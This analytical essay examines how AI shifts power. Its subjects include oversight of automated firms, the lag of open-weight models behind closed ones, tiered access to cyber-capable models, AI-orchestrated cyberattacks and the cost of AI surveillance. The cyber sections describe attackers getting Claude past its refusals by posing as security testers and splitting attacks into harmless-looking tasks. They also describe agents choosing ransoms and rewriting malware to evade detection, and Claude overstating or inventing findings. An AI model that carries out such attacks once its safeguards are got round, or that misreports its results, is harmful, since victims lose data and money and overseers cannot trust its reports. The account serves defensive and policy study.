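Giving work back to people gets harder once those who understood it have left. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers may stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task. If the insurer stopped training claims experts in 2027, its directors would still have the right to switch off its agents in 2035, but they could hardly do so because nobody would be left to handle the claims.

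Full delegation is not inevitable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how independently an agent works, instead of letting its independence grow automatically with its abilities. The insurer could likewise require a person to approve any change to the payment rules, and it could keep enough claims experts to run the business for a month without agents. These precautions cost money, so they are easier to keep if rivals have to take them too.

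### What a human director can guarantee

A law that requires human directors puts every competitor under the same rule. It is also useful because a human director can receive a warning from an employee or a regulator and order the company to stop. Without human directors, it might be unclear who had the authority to give that order.

But the law secures only formal authority. It can require a person to sign the accounts, but she may have read only a one-page summary written by the same AI that prepared them. A rule that requires only a human name would let one person serve as the director of fifty automated companies. This is roughly what has happened by 2041 in the story of the automated corporation, where the legal requirement remains but the human role is mostly nominal.

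Personal liability would give directors a reason to learn more. If a director could lose her own savings because of a payment rule she had approved, she would probably ask for independent tests and slow down changes she didn't understand. She still couldn't read 200 hours of work in a day, but she could refuse to let the company take on more work than its people could check.

Even a well-informed director protects outsiders only if she wants to, or if somebody can hold her to account. Suppose the insurer's owners told their agents to find a pretext for rejecting every expensive claim. A director who agreed with the owners could read every report, keep full control of the agents and make sure they carried out the order.

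## Would the capability spread to many small teams or gather in a few hands?

If an insurer rejected every expensive claim, its customers could switch to another, provided other insurers had agents good enough to compete. If only one insurer had such agents, it might undercut its rivals until customers had no alternative. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Within months of a leading model's release, anyone with suitable hardware could run a similar one, but a few companies controlled the newest models and chose who could use the models' most dangerous abilities.

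### Catching up within months

Open-weight models spread the capability most widely, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded copies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For every day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score and didn't count scores too close to tell which model was better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

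Two government bodies have also measured the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

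| Who measured the gap in 2026 | Type of ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

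The gap may be wider in practice. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI's results fit this. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of translating programs into another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The insurer's ten people, who have old software to translate, might notice a much bigger difference than the public scores suggest.

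A given level of ability also gets cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models at advertised prices, on tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro cost $0.28, making it about 45 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older and cost $12.50. But V4-Pro did worse on a long simulated attack than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model, so the saving doesn't extend to every kind of work.

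Developers who follow also seem to need less computing power than those who lead. Epoch gives Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, a score of 148. GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though it marks its GPT-5 estimate as speculative.

Running such a model still takes powerful hardware. CAISI used specialised data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less. A small team could therefore run roughly last year's best AI on its own machine, but would have to rent or buy much more hardware to run this summer's.

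### Who was allowed to use Mythos and Astra

Developers of closed models can also limit a model's full abilities to selected users, a practice called tiered access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software faults. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

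Anthropic gave its partners the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, among them power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also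 received access. By then organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

This selection makes sense for defence, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, but it also favours organisations that are already important. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, or at most 0.2% of that number.

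The US government then showed that it could overrule a developer. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the government had relaxed the controls about two weeks after the order and that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5. A foreign insurer that had built its claims department on Fable 5 would have lost its agents overnight, whereas it could have kept running an open-weight model on its own computers.

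Anthropic widened access again later in the year. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that some business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software. In October the company introduced three levels of access. Security teams can apply for the one that suits their work, and Anthropic then blocks fewer of their requests.

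OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra in much the same way in September. A limited set of organisations got the model first. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, but without its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved those abilities for a group of testers and planned to extend them through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI therefore chooses who gets this protection while also competing to sell it, and Fortune describes sales of AI for cyber defence as an important source of revenue for the company.

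### The developer's head start

Developers can use a model before anyone else. In the several weeks Anthropic worked with Mythos Preview before announcing it, the company found thousands of previously unknown software faults, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It reported faults to the people who could fix them, but a developer with worse intentions could have exploited them instead.

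Epoch's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months largely leaves out the advantage companies get from using their models before release. It covers only models with enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company had used a model internally for three months before release, its staff would be seven months ahead of people using open-weight models.

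Anthropic did not expect its lead over other companies to last. In June it predicted that many of them would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

### Access, copies and the means to use them

The power people gain from an AI model depends on their other resources as well as their access to it, though discussions of the spread of AI often treat access and power as the same thing. A student with a subscription may have access to the same model as a bank, but the bank can afford to run thousands of copies. Even if the student could run as many, she would not have the bank's customers, payment records or licence. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the things people need in order to profit from an invention, such as data, customers, machinery and legal authority. An activist group and a police force could both use AI to work out where someone lives, but only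 the police could get a warrant to search the house.

Suppose two equally skilled teams of ten do the same project, one with the best closed model and the other with an open-weight model four months behind. If the time horizon of the best AI doubles every four months, the first team's agents have twice the horizon. Under the rough rule from METR's tabletop exercise, this makes the first team about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.39), so it would finish in ten months what takes the other team thirteen.

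Now suppose both teams use the same model, but one runs 300 agents and the other 30,000, about as many as worked on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If the smaller team's agents account for 90% of its project's time, and their work can be divided perfectly, using 100 times as many agents makes the project 9.2 times as fast. In one of Anthropic's experiments, each agent cost $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 300 agents cost $6,750 an hour and 30,000 cost $675,000. The poorer team can get a better model by waiting four months, but waiting won't give it the richer team's budget. If agents become cheaper, the richer team can also buy more of them.

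A better model can be more useful than a hundred times as many copies. If the agents' work takes up less than about a quarter of the project's time, the extra copies save less time than the four-month lead does. Ten people also couldn't read everything that 30,000 agents wrote. Extra copies therefore matter most where a program can check the results, or where nobody minds if many attempts fail.

A short lead could be more valuable than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that ability translates smoothly into speed, but some tasks are impossible for a slightly weaker model. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eleven of 32 steps and then stalled. Running more copies might not have taken it further. Progress also comes in jumps. AISI saw some of the largest in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says that its estimate of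 the gap can't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

A developer could also use its lead to build the next model sooner, widening the gap beyond four months. If its staff were already seven months ahead through internal use, the same rule would make them 1.6 times as fast as people using open-weight models. With METR's higher estimate, a four-month lead would make them about 1.5 times as fast. For work that AI can do and divide among copies, even these corrected leads matter much less than having a hundred times as many copies.

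### Why AI might favour large organisations

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. If training costs a billion dollars, a company with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among developers at the time but warned that a few companies could come to dominate the market. They also worried about companies that own several stages of production, such as cloud computing and the AI that runs on it. If AI came to do much of the economy's work, concentration among its developers could affect every other industry.

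Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig are more concerned with the firms that use AI. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) takes up Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't match the decisions of people who know local circumstances. The insurer's branch manager, for example, may know which garages overcharge for repairs, which is a good reason to let her approve claims. That reason would be weaker if AI recorded what she knew and head office could analyse every branch's records at once. Large firms could then centralise decisions that they now leave to branches or independent companies, even if hundreds of competing developers sold the AI. But this depends on how much local knowledge AI can record, and a manager who expects to lose her authority may keep some of it to herself.

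Free models might not help small organisations much either. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that profiting from open models still takes capital. They reason that information is almost free to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Suppose a small research group publishes a better way to estimate storm damage. A large insurer's AI agents could find it the same day and apply it to a million policies, while the group earned nothing. AI makes useful information easier for everyone to find, but those who can use it at scale gain the most. They want journalists, scientists and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies for a share.

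### The intelligence curse

The most pessimistic of these arguments is about what happens to everybody else. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect large office-based companies to replace their staff from the bottom up. Companies first hire fewer beginners, because agents do the simplest work more cheaply. As the agents improve, hiring stops and layoffs move up the ranks, until the company is a small team of top executives directing a vast number of agents. In a last stage, which they consider their most speculative, some boards replace the executives too.

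Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine fear that a state that could live on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to invest in its people. They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to develop more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Money would also buy more power than it does now, because its owners could turn it directly into labour without persuading talented people to work for them.

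Drago and Laine's own examples show that the outcome isn't fixed. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its people live very well. Democracy isn't the only explanation, because outcomes also differ between autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. AI could remove even that pressure if it also replaced soldiers and officials.

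Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, the curse would be taking hold. But their argument depends on AI replacing most workers, and agents that finish only some tasks of a few hours are far from doing that. A government that collects most of its taxes from working people still has a financial reason to educate them.

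### The case for competition

A more hopeful view is that competition will keep any one company from gaining too much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. When several suppliers offer nearly the same thing, none can charge much more than the rest. The high cost of training doesn't protect the leader for long if others can reach the same level within months using a fraction of the computing power.

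Cheap AI also makes it easier to start a company. Four people with a good idea for managing dental practices could rent the agents they need by the hour instead of raising money to hire thirty programmers. They would do best in markets that require few licences and little equipment. In insurance, they would also need the regulator's permission and enough capital to pay claims.

Competition therefore answers Korinek and Vipra's worry better than it answers the others. It can stop an AI developer from overcharging, but it lowers the price of agents for large companies as well as small ones, and it doesn't give the small ones customers or legal authority. It also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from Chinese developers, and later versions wouldn't spread if these companies kept them closed.

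The evidence so far suggests that small teams will usually have access to AI that is months behind the best, and that differences in money and complementary assets will matter more than that lag. The exceptions are contests where a weaker model fails completely or where someone can do lasting damage before others catch up.

### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to compare 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Participants judged severity and probability only for risks within their expertise.

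They gave the centralisation of power an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. On average, they estimated an 18% chance (confidence interval 12% to 25%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI's risks. With practical and affordable measures, the estimate fell to 11%. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

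The percentages are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage, such as the global collapse of democracy. Two people who answered 18% may therefore have feared very different things. The category also combined the concentration of power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of a dictator, and others of a country where thousands of small firms use AI and a few shareholders collect most of the profit.

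## What could a small group do in cyber operations?

The best evidence about small groups comes from cyberattacks, which were also among the main worries of Saeri and colleagues' specialists. By the end of 2026, individuals and small teams had used agents to attack dozens of organisations at a time, but nobody had shown that they could reliably beat an alert security team.

### Why attacks needed skilled people

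Breaking into a computer network involves a long series of small jobs. Attackers must learn which machines an organisation runs, find a weakness, write a program to use it (an exploit), and work their way to the machines that hold something valuable. They may then have millions of stolen records to sort. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled people who could use them have historically limited such operations.

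If a break-in takes a skilled person 20 hours, she can manage about 100 a year working 40 hours a week. A gang that wanted to attack 1,000 organisations a year would need ten people like her, and would have to pay them all and trust them not to talk to the police. Many organisations were fairly safe because they weren't worth half a week of a specialist's time.

AI agents can now do much of the searching, programming, testing and sorting. People still choose the targets, decide how far to go, and turn what they steal into money or intelligence. The work suits agents because a program can check much of it. For example, a program can test whether a stolen password opens an account, whereas a person at the insurer has to judge whether new claims software treats customers fairly. Attackers can also tolerate far more failure than an insurer can. An agent that breaks into one organisation in twenty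 may be very profitable, while claims software with that success rate would be unusable.

### Thirty targets, with four to six decisions each

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and it is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

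People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shortest jobs needed the least human time and the longest needed the most, one person could keep 18 to 30 such jobs going at once.

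The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10% to 20%, which would mean each person got five to ten times as much done. The short reviews don't include the work of building the system or checking Claude's claims, which was necessary because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Testing a password takes seconds, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public may take someone who knows the subject.

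The attackers also had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse such work. They claimed to be testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Human hackers would probably have realised they were taking part in an attack, but an agent that sees only one small task has much less evidence to judge by.

Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, and Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. It published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the attack on their own networks, so outsiders couldn't check the figure of 80% to 90%. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected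 its summary, which had put the rate at thousands of requests per second when it was often several per second.

Later cases make the division of labour between people and AI look plausible, but the percentage is a rough estimate by Anthropic, which promotes its models for cyber defence. The campaign is also weak evidence of what amateurs could do, because Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards.

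### One criminal and 17 organisations

A case from a few months earlier involved a much smaller attacker. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from many organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The Japan Times (2025) puts the number of victims at 17 or more, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to The Hacker News (2025), Claude selected which data to take and set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 based on its analysis of the victims' finances.

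Claude did some of the work of an accountant as well as a programmer. It read the accounts of 17 organisations and judged what each could afford, which would have taken a person working alone days. Even at the lowest ransom, the demands would have totalled almost $1.3 million, though the published figures don't show whether anyone paid.

Anthropic later wrote that people had still been directing the operations in cases like this one. The criminal set the goal but let Claude choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the criminal gave up real authority over both decisions. Doing so carried little risk, because an extortionist loses very little by demanding the wrong amount.

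### The attacks of 2026

By 2026 many kinds of attackers were working this way. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves. The cases below come from Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Who attacked | Whom they attacked | What people still did |
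|---|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mainly adjusted the automated system |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Built the system, used its results and carried out some break-ins |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Set the limits of the work for each target |
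| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers | Chose the targets and gave the agents their tasks |

The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if one did, rewrote the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to make more work for attackers by learning to recognise a tool, because somebody then had to build another. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

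The Chinese-speaking group's agents searched around the clock for unknown faults in security products. One of its automated systems found more than a dozen possible faults in a month. Some may not have been usable, but the group also produced working exploits, so AI was easing the shortage of exploits as well as of people.

A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected digital keys to the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

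The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. For a month, the activist ran the agents entirely on AI access stolen from paying customers. A small group normally can't afford as many agents as a large company, but a thief can make someone else pay for them until the victim notices the bill. The criminal who attacked the AI companies tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

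Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they don't show what a typical criminal does with AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About 67% had used AI to write malicious software. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, but this time it published technical traces for several of the cases, and other defenders can look for those traces.

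### A free tool and cheap models

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has documented attacks that didn't depend on the best models. Its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program that turns a goal written in ordinary language into tasks for several AI agents. The developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security tests, and criminals were using it by August. Some of them gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal information of roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

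The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies continued to circulate. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations visible from the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. The attackers mostly ran ARTEX on cheap models from DeepSeek's Flash family, so restricting the cyber abilities of Mythos or Astra to selected users would not have stopped them. The FBI found that these DeepSeek models had no observable safeguards against requests presented as security tests.

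Early figures for such attacks can be too high. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that one attack, through a supplier of backup services, had given access to more than 2,250 systems belonging to the supplier's customers. A later version of the alert, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an AI-assisted attack. Neither article explains how much of the work AI did.

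### What models can do in simulated networks

Britain's AISI has measured the trend with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

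In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance alone could explain the difference between three and six. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also measures a time horizon for shorter cyber tasks, at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates for these two models are very uncertain because the models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks took people eight hours or more.

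In the 32-step simulation, the model started with access to the network, and nobody was trying to stop it. It also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could try one noisy method after another. A real attacker who triggers an alarm may lose access that took weeks to get. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

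AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

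A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attacking thirty networks like the one in the range would cost about $5,000, so computing costs would hardly limit even a very small group.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Help Net Security also describes a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. So the test, like the earlier ones, mostly measured what a model can do once it is inside a network.

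Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since larger budgets, better tools or a person guiding the model might improve it.

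### Finding faults quickly and repairing them slowly

Defenders can use the same models to get more done. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several weaknesses, including a previously unknown mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders also know their own systems and have permission to examine them, whereas an attacker has to work out what is there from the outside.

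But finding a fault protects nobody until users install the repair. Suppose a software company needs ten days to find a fault and five to write the repair, and its customers take another 30 days to install it. If AI cuts the first 15 days to one, the whole process still takes 31 days, down from 45. Customers may have to test an update before they trust it, and a hospital can't simply restart its systems in the middle of the day.

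A published repair also shows attackers where the fault was, and Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly repaired faults among the common methods of opportunistic criminals. If customers took 30 days to update, attackers who needed 20 days to turn a repair into an exploit would have ten days to use it. If agents cut that work to one day, the attackers would have 29 days. Faster discovery could therefore leave slow customers worse off unless they also update faster.

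The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with faults within hours, not days. It also advises them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline if they can't be maintained, and practise recovering from an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. Disconnecting a machine works however fast attackers become, but an insurer that processes claims with 20-year-old software may have nothing to replace it with.

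Speed matters just as much once an attack has begun. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic that may set off alarms, but Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* explains that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. If an alarm sounds at midnight and the security staff start at eight, a three-hour attack will have ended five hours before they arrive. An automated system could disconnect the affected machine within minutes, but a false alarm might then stop the insurer from paying claims, so its managers would have to decide how much they trusted the system to act alone. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports that the FBI has begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against such fast attacks.

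### Small attackers, large defenders or whoever is first

For faults in widely used software, access to a new model matters most. Defenders who get it first can repair faults before attackers know about them. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, as Epoch AI estimated in October, the selected users of GPT-6 Astra would have until around March or April 2027 to repair faults before an open-weight model matches it.

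Exclusive access to one model can lose its value sooner. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This weakens the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it means that two companies had models with similar abilities within weeks of each other.

Large organisations are better placed than small ones to respond to attacks. A bank can pay for a security team to work overnight, while a small firm may have the same vulnerabilities and nobody on duty to notice an alert. None of the simulations has tested a model against a team like the bank's.

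Cheaper attacks could also make profitable targets of small firms that used to be too much trouble. Suppose one attempt in fifty against small firms succeeds and earns the attacker $20,000, so the average attempt earns $400. A specialist who spends 20 hours on each attempt and values her time at $100 an hour loses $1,600 on average. If an agent can make the attempt for $168, as in AISI's test, the attacker gains $232 on average. Real costs will differ from those in this example.

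Small attackers therefore probably have the advantage against small or neglected organisations, while large defenders probably have it when they can respond quickly. But large organisations rely on smaller ones. ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and old services, and the ShinyHunters attacker reached the data of about 200 organisations by breaking into one supplier. A bank with an excellent security team can still lose its customers' data if the company that stores its backups has nobody on duty at night.

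## How does AI change the number of people surveillance needs?

Anyone who copies a million private messages, whether by theft or with a court order, still has to find out what they say. Computers made copying easy decades ago, but reading still took human time, so governments and companies could collect far more than they could use. Language models remove much of that limit because they can do the reading.

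The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, shows how many people surveillance used to need. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, an article on the Stasi's archives, counts 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, more than three times the ratio of the Soviet KGB. Its central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Individual files ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

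Even the Stasi could not read everything. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of its records, officers in postal uniforms worked in secret rooms at East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices. They filtered all the post by set criteria and examined only some of it closely, such as international mail. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, they would have read about 670 words per citizen each day, roughly what two people say in five minutes on the telephone. Many of them had other jobs that a language model can't do, such as guarding politicians or checking passports.

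### Ten million people, 67 billion tokens

If ten million people each write 5,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, they produce 50 billion words a day. One person can read 120,000 words in eight hours, so reading everything would take about 417,000 full-time readers. That is more than four times the Stasi's staff, for a population smaller than East Germany's.

The same text is about 67 billion tokens, the units that language model providers charge for. The table assumes a price of $0.10 per million tokens for a small model and uses the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It compares the resulting costs with the cost of human readers paid $50 a day, a very low wage.

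| Who or what reads the text | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 417,000 people | $21 million |
| Mythos Preview | $1.7 million |
| Cheap model | $6,700 |
| Cheap model for everything, then Mythos Preview for the most suspicious 1% | $23,000 |

An agency would probably choose something like the last option and use the cheap model to discard gossip and shopping lists. Providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, but short notes on the suspicious messages would add little to the cost.

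By the same calculation, a company whose 1,000 employees wrote this much would need 42 people to read it all, and hardly any company would pay for that. The cheap model would read it all for 67 cents a day, and Mythos Preview for $167.

These figures leave out the work of obtaining the text, dealing with false alarms and acting on the results. False alarms alone can take a lot of staff time. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are organising a banned strike. A model that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so only one name in twelve would be right. If an officer needs two hours to check each name, 136 officers could work through the list in a month. If the model produced an equally long list every day, checking it would take about 2,700 officers.

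The number of staff needed then depends mainly on the number of false alarms and very little on how much people write. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people could skip the checks and manage with fewer officers, but people have less reason to obey if they expect to be punished whatever they do.

Arresting 900 organisers also takes police, cells and courts, but blocking their bank cards or cancelling their passports might take only a few database entries.

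### Naming the author of an anonymous account

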